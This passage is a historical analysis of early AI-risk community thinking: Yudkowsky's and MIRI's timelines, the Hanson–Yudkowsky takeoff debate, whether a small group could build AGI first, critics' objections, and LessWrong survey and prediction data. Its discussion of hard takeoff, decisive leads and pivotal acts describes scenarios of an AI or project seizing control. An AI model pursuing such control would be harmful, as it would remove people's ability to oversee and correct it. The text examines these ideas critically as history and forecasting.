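Yudkowsky stopped naming a year but still wrote as if there were a deadline. His November 2002 appeal refers only to humanity's "continuing acceleration toward the Singularity". A month later, explaining why the institute worked on AI rather than on enhancing human intelligence, he wrote that "Moore's Law goes on ticking" (a reader quoted the message back to him in 2008). Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2004 he wrote that, as things stood, an AI with a badly chosen goal was going to destroy the Earth, with "an unknown deadline and Moore's Law ticking".

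Cheaper computers had helped the plan of 2000, which needed AI to arrive before nanotechnology. In 2004 they were a threat, because the theory now had to be finished before somebody else built an AI. Yudkowsky reasoned that more computing power lets people find a working AI by trial and error without understanding it, but "helps not at all" with making one Friendly. He concluded that the skill needed to destroy the world fell each year, while the skill needed to save it stayed the same. He worried most about well-meaning academic and corporate researchers with venture capital.

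Emerson's bulletin was less consistent. It linked to a page on why Moore's Law was bad for Friendly AI research, but its answers to common questions still described speeding up AI as the way "to accelerate the singularity", which had been the founders' goal in 2000.

The deadline was vaguer still by 2010, when the institute wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that it suspected AI would need new insight rather than just better hardware. Nobody can predict the date of an insight from chip prices. The institute's 2001 forecast gave a range and a best guess, but the 2002 appeal and the 2004 bulletin give no year, so it is unclear from them whether Yudkowsky had come to expect AGI later or had only stopped announcing when he expected it.

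The stated reason for the turn to theory was a new belief about goals and the consequences of a mistake. The sense of urgency was there both before and after, so it is hard to argue that short timelines caused the turn.

### Building a community, and funding an AGI project

MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it focused mainly on establishing communities and fields of inquiry concerned with reducing existential risk and with solving problems well in general. It held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in May 2006 and ran one every year until 2012.

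Yudkowsky spent much of the period writing the essays on reasoning that he finished in April 2009. Late that year the institute (SIAI) invited visiting fellows to join projects that included improving the LessWrong wiki, making popular videos about AI risk, and researching decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

Training people to reason better, so that some of them might later do the research, is a slow way to meet a deadline. It suggests that the institute either thought it had years to spare or saw no faster way to get the researchers it needed. The second explanation seems more likely, because Yudkowsky hoped in 2003 that a book would bring in programmers.

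Yudkowsky held throughout these years that theory should come first, but the institute as a whole did not follow this position consistently. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, the founder of an AGI company called Novamente, its director of research. The next year it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer. Goertzel had long wanted to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) advertised for people to help finish a seed AI that he believed could start a hard takeoff. According to Timelines Wiki, he stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had put less emphasis on OpenCog.

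### Goertzel's objection and the replies

In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay disagreeing with the Singularity Institute. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also carried it. He defined the institute's "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI would be highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that AGI carried significant risks but rejected the claim that disaster was nearly certain without a theory.

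In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had found no clear statement of the argument, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore assembled one himself. In his version, an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff. The resulting mind would probably not share humanity's complex and fragile values, because the vast majority of possible minds do not, and so it would not keep people around. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense given the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He also questioned the word "provably", because a proof applies to the real world only under assumptions that somebody has to judge reasonable.

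He proposed instead to build primitive AGIs and experiment with them, which he expected would lead to a useful theory of how AGIs behave and how to give them good values.

One reader on LessWrong argued that if Goertzel expected his AI to settle on exactly the right goals before a hard takeoff fixed them in place, he was already working on Friendly AI, and the only dispute was whether his method would work. Another thought Goertzel had misstated the problem of fragile values. In this reader's view, the main danger was that programmers underestimated how hard it was to put even roughly human values into a machine and would settle for a crude substitute, rather than that roughly human values would drift.

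Neither reply shows that experiments are useless. Researchers can get ideas for a theory by experimenting on a weak AI, even if the results cannot prove that a stronger AI will be safe. The four-step argument is only a reason not to launch a self-improving system that nobody understands. Goertzel's objection is therefore stronger against the institute's habit of theorising without systems to study than against its refusal to launch such a system. The objection is stronger still if takeoff is gradual, because each system is then similar enough to the next for the lessons to carry over.

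Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had raised a similar objection in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so those who waited for it were unlikely to be first. One commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, but accepted work on AGI designs as a way to learn about the problem, provided it stayed strictly subordinate to Friendly AI. Another suggested that if one group finished the theory while a second was finishing an AGI, they might be able to combine the results.

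A simple calculation separates the disagreement about dates from the disagreement about danger. If a careless rival's AGI always ends in disaster, a group that waits for a theory succeeds only if it finishes both the theory and the AGI before its rivals finish theirs, which has probability *t*. A group that skips the theory succeeds only if it finishes first, which has probability *f*, and its AGI then turns out well by luck, which has probability *g*. Waiting is better whenever *t* is greater than *f* × *g*. If *f* is 50%, *t* has to be above 0.5% when *g* is 1%, and above 10% when *g* is 20%.

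As Legg pointed out, shorter timelines reduce *t*, the chance of finishing the theory in time. But Yudkowsky compared building an AGI without the theory to playing a lottery, which implies that *g*, the chance of such an AGI turning out well, is close to zero. In that case, even a very small *t* is enough to justify waiting for the theory.

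## The claim that a small group could reach AGI before everyone else

How likely a careful group is to finish in time depends on its rivals and on how much their size helps them. If only a huge organisation can build AGI, a charity with a few researchers will not get there first, however good its theory is. Yudkowsky thought size might matter very little. Put in full, the claim is that a small, well-chosen group could build a safe AGI before any larger organisation built a dangerous one, with enough of a lead to settle what happened afterwards. It combines four beliefs:

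- AGI depends on a few deep insights more than on money, staff or computing power.
- The group that has the insights can keep them private.
- A hard takeoff turns a small lead into a decisive one.
- A careful group can afford the extra work of making its AGI safe and still finish first.

The institute's 2001 plan for a private team assumed most of this. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held the main public debate about it in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky reworked his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. His scenario became known as "a brain in a box in a basement".

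### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence came from evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of cell, yet only humans have reached the Moon. He inferred that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. If so, a programmer who found the right design might not need much hardware or a large staff.

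In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. We know why a star would be hard to build, since someone would have to gather a vast amount of hydrogen. Nobody knew how to build a mind, and he argued that people mistake this confusion for difficulty. He expected progress to come from very able researchers with the freedom to follow an idea for years. Governments had a poor record with that kind of research, so a government project did not worry him much.

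This shows that AGI might be easy to build once someone has the right insight, but gives little reason to think it would be. When nobody understands a problem, the work left after the key insight could be large or small. In 1900 nobody knew how to release the energy in atoms. Once physicists had worked it out, the United States still needed more than 100,000 people to make a bomb.

Hanson put more weight on knowledge than on design. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because he thought a mind is useful mainly for the many things it knows. He also argued that innovation in most industries comes mostly from many small improvements by different people, and that famous breakthroughs add only a little. On this view, a cleverly designed AI built in a basement would start with no knowledge, and supplying it would take the sort of effort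 that large organisations are good at.

The same disagreement came up in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, met three critics to discuss the institute's strategy. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited and partly paraphrased transcript of the meeting.

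At one point Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then distinguished older networks, whose admirers had enjoyed not understanding them, from newer "deep belief" networks, whose inner workings researchers could partly inspect. His remark was therefore less sweeping than it sounds, but neural networks are now the basis of every leading AI system, and their makers improved them largely by making them bigger. A group that hopes to win by insight has to recognise which insights matter, and in 2013 Yudkowsky was focused on other approaches.

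### Whether a discovery stays private

An insight gives a group a lead only until others have it too. Hanson thought improvements usually spread, because firms buy tools from one another, staff change jobs, and rivals copy whatever seems to work. He expected the same among AI developers, and argued that AIs able to exchange knowledge and components would outcompete AIs that worked alone.

Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard for different AIs to exchange what they had learned. Nobody building a chess program in 2008 could buy ready-made chess knowledge and plug it in. Databases of old games existed, but each program had to turn the games into something it could use. This is a good argument that what one AI learns would be hard to transfer to another, but a much weaker argument that the ideas behind the AI would stay private, because researchers can carry those in their heads.

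*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a better version of the argument. The country that knows most does not pull further and further ahead, even if knowledge helps people gain more knowledge. Yudkowsky's explanation was that knowledge crosses borders, so poorer countries can import what richer ones have discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because human genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether the leading AI project pulls away therefore depends on whether other projects can adopt its advances.

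Hanson had good reason to choose countries, since AI researchers publish papers, attend the same conferences and move between employers. Yudkowsky's case depended on either a project that deliberately cut itself off or an AI that made its own discoveries too quickly for anyone to copy them.

MIRI also took secrecy seriously because somebody could use knowledge of Friendly AI to build an AGI. In the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that because of this risk, the real dispute about working with academics was how much of the problem researchers could tackle in public. Yudkowsky said that 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals and the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. On those figures, publishing all the results would reveal most of a method for building AGI.

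Karnofsky thought Friendly AI needed to become an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with the government taking control of it.

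The atomic bomb was the example both sides had in mind. In MIRI's January 2014 *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Yudkowsky described the physicist Leó Szilárd as a "lone genius figure" who foresaw nuclear weapons and arranged for Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. He doubted that a modern president would read such a letter. Karnofsky thought society had become better at noticing strange new dangers, because wealth had paid for more institutions and more people with time to think about them. Szilárd's story supports the idea that one person can see a danger early, but it is a poor model for a small group building the technology in a basement, since his letter helped start one of the largest government projects in history.

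### From a small lead to a decisive one

If two projects' AIs both double in capability every *D*, and one project is ahead by a time *L*, the leader's AI is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival's. With a doubling time of one year, a three-month lead makes it 19% more capable, which is enough for an advantage in business but hardly enough to control the world. With a doubling time of one week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. The formula does not depend on the group's size, so a tiny group with a short lead could get far ahead of everyone else if takeoff were fast enough.

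Yudkowsky expected such a takeoff because an AI could work on its own design. One illustration, which he used in several forms over the years, starts with engineers who need eighteen months to double the speed of computer chips. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling and finish the second in nine months. The third would take four and a half months, and the infinite series of doublings would take 36 months in total. The example illustrates how growth changes when a system improves itself. It is not a forecast, since real chips would run into physical limits and factories would take time to build.

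*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each neutron leads on average to *k* more, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*^*n* after *n* rounds. After a hundred rounds, a *k* of 0.98 leaves 13% of the original number, while a *k* of 1.02 produces more than seven times the original number. A project whose AI has just crossed the threshold could therefore look much like its rivals but soon leave them far behind.

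Hanson thought the next great economic transition might make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of years, but he doubted that the growth would happen in one place. Near the end of the 2008 debate, he described Yudkowsky's scenario as a single AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant some sixty doublings in its capability, or one roughly every three hours, and thought Yudkowsky had offered very little argument for anything so extreme.

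He also imagined a company called UberTool that made tools for making better tools, kept them to itself, and then took over one industry after another. The nearest real precedent he found was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s set out to improve its own methods with the tools it built. The laboratory had some remarkable ideas but never came close to taking over the economy.

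Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better screens and pointing devices helped Engelbart's engineers with a small part of their work, but didn't improve their brains, which did the hard part. An AI that rewrote its own mind would improve the part that did the hard work. Because of this difference, Engelbart's work and other precedents offer little evidence about how fast such an AI would improve. Both men were extrapolating, Hanson from the history of economies and Yudkowsky from the evolution of the brain.

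Steinhardt took something like Hanson's side in 2013. In its summary of the disagreements, MIRI (2014) recorded his view that AIs below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of later ones. Yudkowsky thought that building a very powerful AGI involves the AI working on itself.

Ben Garfinkel, the critic of Yudkowsky's early forecasts, later gave a different reason to doubt that one group would get so far ahead. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he described a more gradual path, in which AI systems take over more tasks each year and individual systems become steadily more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems exist. On this path, there is no single moment when one project has an AGI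 and everyone else has nothing.

A gradual takeoff makes a lead harder to use. It also gives a careful group less need to be first, because the group could study other projects' small failures and publish a remedy.

### The price of being careful

To reach AGI first, a group that takes the time to make its AGI safe needs a lead over its careless rivals longer than the time the safety work adds. Suppose that work adds four years, and that without it the group could build an AGI in nine years and everyone else in twelve. The group would then need thirteen years to build a safe AGI, and would finish a year after its rivals.

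Muehlhauser expected the extra work to be substantial. He told the 2013 meeting that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. Someone who thought about safety from the start would choose a very different design, as engineers do for an aeroplane's autopilot, because they need guarantees about how the system will behave. This view is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI depends on a few deep insights. Assembling a kluge takes many engineers and no great theory, so if that is the fastest route, the rivals who take it will be those with the most staff.

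Steinhardt thought the group could choose how much of this burden to bear. Technical work could make it possible to add safety later in an AGI's development. Building safety in from the start required the least technical work, but then someone would have to persuade AI developers to adopt the safe design. Yudkowsky did not believe in adding safety late. He had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and handing its makers results that would save them.

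Yudkowsky was more flexible about components. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a visual system that Google had built by ordinary statistical learning. He was basically happy with that, provided people understood the learning algorithm reasonably well and the component did not make decisions about how the AI changed itself. A small group could therefore lower its costs by borrowing a good deal from the rest of the industry, but the industry would have had the same parts first.

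Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser raised a further difficulty in the conversation of January 2014. They thought research on making AI more capable was easier to divide among many people and funders than research on making it safe. They therefore worried that faster economic growth might be harmful, since it would speed up capability research more than safety research. According to MIRI's summary, they were much less sure of this than of the intelligence explosion.

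If they were right, however, larger groups have an advantage in the race to AGI. The beliefs are compatible if AGI still depends on an insight that money cannot buy, even though money helps with everything else. The small group then has to find that insight before its rivals, which can hire far more people to look for it.

### Whether "someone" meant MIRI

A person can believe that a small group might build the first AGI without expecting to be part of that group. The record supports two readings of what MIRI intended.

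On the ambitious reading, MIRI meant to build the AGI itself. Yudkowsky wrote that the "someone" who had to do it was "us". He reasoned similarly in the 2013 meeting, saying that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem and that he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map out all the theoretical problems in the way, and to find the money to pay them.

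On the modest reading, MIRI produced research for whoever might need it and kept open the option of building an AGI itself. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser explained the wording of the bylaws MIRI had rewritten early that year. MIRI's stated purposes were to do relevant research, raise awareness, advise researchers, leaders and the public, and "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser emphasized "as necessary". He called the wording a compromise with Yudkowsky, who usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try, and hoped it would never have to.

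Yudkowsky's own position was looser than the slogan. He told Karnofsky that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it would have to happen in a project far more concerned about safety than any then visible in AI. He did not name such a project and seems not to have known of one, so in practice the only candidate was MIRI or a group very like it.

The compromise shows that MIRI's two most prominent people disagreed, and each reading fits one of them. The transcript also suggests that neither had a worked-out plan for winning a race. When Karnofsky said the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and his team, Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky said he did not really think in those terms, but saw the problem and tried to pull resources towards it.

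In the public discussion of MIRI's strategy that year, Muehlhauser wrote that in the most likely route to success, MIRI would not build most of a Friendly AI. He expected at least a few better-funded organisations to slowly start taking the problem seriously. But if AGI came in only twenty years, MIRI and a few allied groups might be the only ones ready to try.

A short timeline thus made it more necessary for MIRI to build the AGI itself, but left it less time to become capable of doing so. On a long timeline, MIRI could hand its results to a larger organisation. Muehlhauser also worried that if powerful people ignored the problem until AGI was only a few decades away, the mathematics might be very hard to finish in time. This gave him a reason to start the research early, whichever organisation eventually used it.

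### Too many conditions and too few people

In May 2012, Karnofsky had explained in a long LessWrong post why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. One objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many separate conditions, and so was much less likely than it sounded. If each of the four beliefs behind the small-group claim has a 70% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Yudkowsky could reply that a 6% chance of saving the world is worth a great deal of effort, as his own method of 2000 implies, but he would then have to compare that effort with other uses of the same people and money.

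Karnofsky also thought that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which works out possible actions and shows them to a person without carrying them out, much as Google Maps suggests a route. In the 2013 meeting, he argued that Friendly AI might be so hard that nobody had a real chance of solving it without more advanced AI tools, so researchers should wait for a laboratory in which they could "poke" an AI. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that by the time the tools were much better there might be no time left to use them, and that an AI extremely helpful with such problems might not be safe.

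Both sides wanted more people working on the problem but disagreed about where to find them. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their own schemes could fail, although computer security experts do this routinely. He considered this one of several scarce abilities, and saw its scarcity as a reason not to rely on academics. Steinhardt said that his doctoral adviser was always telling him to criticise his ideas more, so the ability plainly existed in universities. Karnofsky thought that people would criticise their ideas properly once they took the subject seriously. Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky's evidence that the skill was rare came entirely from Friendly AI, a field with almost nobody in it.

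Yudkowsky declined to offer a theory of why he was special. He said he was reporting what he saw, and would be glad to learn that the National Security Agency had been running a better Friendly AI project all along. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had tried to win over academics. Yudkowsky thought it had failed, and said a lot of his strategy came from this.

The critics have the stronger argument here. The lack of good work in a field that barely exists is weak evidence about what able people would do if they entered it. Yudkowsky was more justified in refusing to count on them to enter it, because few had done so by 2013.

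A few days after the meeting, the blogger Chris Hallquist criticised the small-group idea in a LessWrong post on "lone genius bias". He wrote that he was puzzled by Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organisation like MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. He suspected that people are too ready to believe stories in which one brilliant person outdoes a large institution. Such a bias would explain why the claim appealed to people, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Hallquist's case against the claim itself depends on the other half of his post, which discusses how much additional researchers contribute.

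Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, had been raising objections since 2004. In late 2025 he criticized the early field's ambition to "race to build a Friendly AI before someone builds an unFriendly AI". One commenter defended the race, arguing that even very good regulation only provides more time and that somebody must eventually solve the technical problem. The commenter used "racing" to mean working fast, not trying to beat anyone.

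Another commenter replied that the world may need a Friendly AI first, but that it could still be unwise for any particular group to make building one its main plan. The commenter thought OpenAI had made the same mistake when its mission drifted from ensuring that AGI benefits humanity to being the one that builds it. The commenter also accused MIRI of having kept its research closed, trusted nobody else with the job, and relied on a pivotal act, a single large action that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. People outside a small group have to trust that it is as careful as it believes. If several groups each decide that they are the careful one and try to be first, they create the race that they all feared.

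### How small teams have fared

In a 2022 online argument about Yudkowsky's record, one participant cited DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence for his view that a small group could reach AGI before everyone else. DeepMind began in 2010 with three founders, and OpenAI opened in December 2015 with a small research staff. The participant wrote that in software it is fairly common for about ten people to outperform a team of more than a thousand. In 2016, newcomers could still catch up with existing AGI projects, though an observer at the time could have said those projects were already too big.

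His opponent granted that far fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that perhaps fewer than ten had made GPT-3 a year later, depending on how one counted those who built the computing systems behind it (its paper has 31 authors). But later projects were larger, and their results came mostly from scale and engineering. The opponent added that founders of AI companies usually expand them greatly before they produce their most impressive systems. Ten months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a list of contributors, and someone in the discussion counted 290 names on it. The defender of small teams accepted this as evidence against the idea, and had already become more doubtful of it over the previous year.

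The histories of the two companies support the opponent's view. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Both companies started small but then needed the resources of a much larger one, unlike a small team that works alone until it has built AGI.

AI projects have grown since then. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. By these figures, Grok 4 took more than 1,500 times as many operations to train as GPT-3, which was released five years earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, over 300 times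 the budget for the first three years of Yudkowsky's plan from 2000. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres within four years.

These figures are strong evidence against the belief that insight matters more than resources, though they do not show that insight is unimportant. Eight researchers at Google supplied a crucial idea in their 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But they worked inside a very large company and published their design, which OpenAI used to build the GPT models. This fits Hanson's account of innovation well.

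Companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or design, but several rivals had models of similar ability within about a year. A lead of that length has been worth a lot of money, but it has not let any company shut out its rivals.

The belief about takeoff is harder to test, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns what happens after an AI can do most of the work of improving itself. The defender of small teams turned to this argument in 2022, suggesting that a team with sole access to much better programming tools might pull ahead. The opponent replied that companies were selling such tools to everyone, which made the scenario closer to Hanson's than to Yudkowsky's. That could change if a company kept its best AI for its own research. But the company would first have to pay the current cost of training that AI, so the small group with the decisive lead would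 most likely be a team inside one of the largest AI companies.

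## What members of the community predicted when they were asked, 2009 onward

The argument over small groups involved a handful of people, who mostly mentioned dates in passing. LessWrong began surveying its readers in 2009, and their answers are the best measure of what the wider community expected in those years. The typical reader's timeline was long, even by the standards of AI researchers at the time.

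### The LessWrong surveys

The first four surveys all asked for the date of the Singularity.

| Survey | What it asked for | People who took it | Median answer | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A year in which the Singularity might take place | about 170 | 2067 | 58 |
| 2011 | The year of the Singularity | 1,090 | 2080 | 69 |
| 2012 | The year with an even chance on either side, if a Singularity ever happens | 1,195 | not reported | – |
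| 2013 | The year of the Singularity | 1,636, of whom 1,195 answered this question | 2089 | 76 |

According to *2011 Survey Results*, a quarter of the dates respondents gave that year were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later. The median respondent was 25. One reader calculated that a person of that age could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date.

A Singularity is not quite the same as AGI. Someone who expected a slow takeoff might put AGI in 2050 and the Singularity decades later, and someone else might expect people to reach the Singularity by enhancing human brains. But readers who shared Yudkowsky's belief in a hard takeoff would expect both at nearly the same time.

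The surveys of 2009 and 2011 also left it unclear whether people should allow for the chance that no Singularity ever happens. Suppose Carol thinks there is a two-thirds chance of one and that, if it does happen, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2080 and a 75% chance it comes by 2150. She could reasonably answer 2080. She could just as reasonably answer 2150, because the overall probability she gives to a Singularity is only 33% by 2080 and does not reach 50% until 2150. The 2012 survey removed this ambiguity, but its published results left out the answers.

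A few extreme answers made the means useless. The mean in 2009 was the year 9899, which the organiser blamed on one person who had written 100,000. There were probably other extreme answers, because with about 170 respondents, one answer of 100,000 would add less than 600 years to the mean. In 2013 the mean was over 160 billion years in the future. When the organiser removed dates in the past and dates with more than four digits, the mean fell to 2150, while the median only moved from 2090 to 2089. The medians are therefore fairly trustworthy as summaries of the answers.

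The surveys are less trustworthy as summaries of the community, because people chose whether to take part. Only 43 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 worked in AI, and about half of the 2013 respondents had never posted anything on the site. The answers are the views of the site's readers, many of whom were students and only a few of whom would ever do research on the subject.

One reader of the 2011 survey results found that members who were more attached to the community expected the Singularity sooner, were more likely to give a date at all, and were more likely to consider unfriendly AI the greatest threat to humanity. The reader measured attachment by combining how much of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality members had read, how long they had been around, and their "karma", the points they had earned from other users' votes. The analysis does not give the difference in years. None of the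 surveys reported the answers of MIRI's staff separately. The staff's own estimates had moved earlier by 2017.

The median predicted date for the Singularity moved 22 years later between 2009 and 2013. The timing is odd, since by the end of that period Steinhardt was telling Yudkowsky that neural networks were the hottest thing around. But individual readers may not have changed their minds. The number of respondents grew more than sixfold between the first two surveys, and if newcomers expected the Singularity later than existing members did, their arrival alone would have moved the median. Turnover stayed high, and only about 40% of 2013 respondents had also taken part the year before.

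Long timelines may also explain why many readers did not pick AI as the most likely disaster. The 2012 survey asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI got 13.5% of the answers, behind environmental collapse at 14.5% and an engineered pandemic at 23%. A reader who expected the Singularity in the 2080s would think AI had little time to cause a disaster before 2100.

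Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, did not commit himself to an early date either. In his May 2013 essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, he argued that nobody could be confident (about 70% sure) that AI would come within thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred. Someone could give AI a 65% chance of arriving by 2043, or a 65% chance of arriving after 2113, and still agree with him. The typical LessWrong reader's date was also well within the range he allowed.

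### A database of other people's predictions

Some research supported Muehlhauser's caution. The Singularity Institute had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre on threats to humanity, and Kaj Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute.

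Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the middle of any range, and if a predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. Vaguer statements required judgement, since "within thirty years" might mean a date thirty years away or a range centred on fifteen years.

The predicted dates varied widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. But about a third of the predictions put AI roughly fifteen to twenty-five years away, and the fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem important now, with little risk of being proved wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering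 only weak evidence that experts favour such dates.

They had expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data, because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AGI gets that feedback. They also distinguished insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money. Engineers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. If AGI depended on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky believed, then he had particular reason to give a wide range of dates for it.

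The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The analysis had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified, and took the label "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which came after they had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

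AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, had sorted the predictors by field, and Armstrong used its groups to re-examine how far ahead their predicted dates were. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were ten to twenty-five years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups were small, and the new window was wider than the old one, but the preference for dates about two decades away appeared in every group except the last. The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers matters for MIRI, whose founders had set out to build AGI. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so those who work on it will tend to predict early dates.

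Armstrong and Sotala also used the database to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. This is good evidence against the law as stated, but under this test a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years is an exception to the law, even though that person also hopes to be alive for it.

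The predictors' ages offer a better test of whether people chose dates they could live to see, since older people would then have to choose nearer dates. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and predicted waiting time in its own version of the data (a correlation of −0.017), so the wish to live to see AGI does not seem to explain the dates in the database.

### People who publish their dates

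That version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 predictions, down from 95 in the original. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of whole surveys, predictions that were not really about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few that Wang and Potter had missed.

AI Impacts recorded what each statement implied instead of estimating one date per person. Someone who says "There will be no AI by 2080" thinks AI is less likely than not by then, but might expect it in 2090 or in 3000. The median date until which people called AI unlikely was 2033, and the median date from which they called it likely was 2037. In predictions made since 2000, the median date from which AGI researchers called AI likely was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers.

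AI Impacts then compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. For example, the median date from one set of interviews with AI researchers was 2062, eleven years later than the median for AI researchers in the database. About half of the surveys had later dates than comparable public statements, and the rest had roughly the same dates. Overall, AI Impacts thought the survey dates were later by something like a decade. The true gap may be larger, because a person who publicly agrees that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2040, and the database would record only 2060.

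This is probably because people with a surprising or urgent opinion have more reason to publish it than people who think AGI is eighty years away.

This kind of selection can give a community a false impression of its own views. In 2011, about a quarter of the LessWrong readers who gave a date for the Singularity chose 2050 or earlier. If they were five times as likely as the rest to write about the subject, they would produce more than 60% of the community's published dates. A newcomer who learned the community's views from its posts would wrongly conclude that most members expected the Singularity by 2050. If newcomers then adjusted their own estimates to fit in, that impression would become more accurate over time.

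The figure of five is only an illustration, because nobody measured how much more often LessWrong members who predicted early dates wrote. But the 2011 survey suggests that they did write more, since the members with the earliest dates tended to have the most karma, which people earn by writing. Outsiders knew the community mainly through its most active writers, whose timelines were probably shorter than their readers'.

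### AI researchers in the same years

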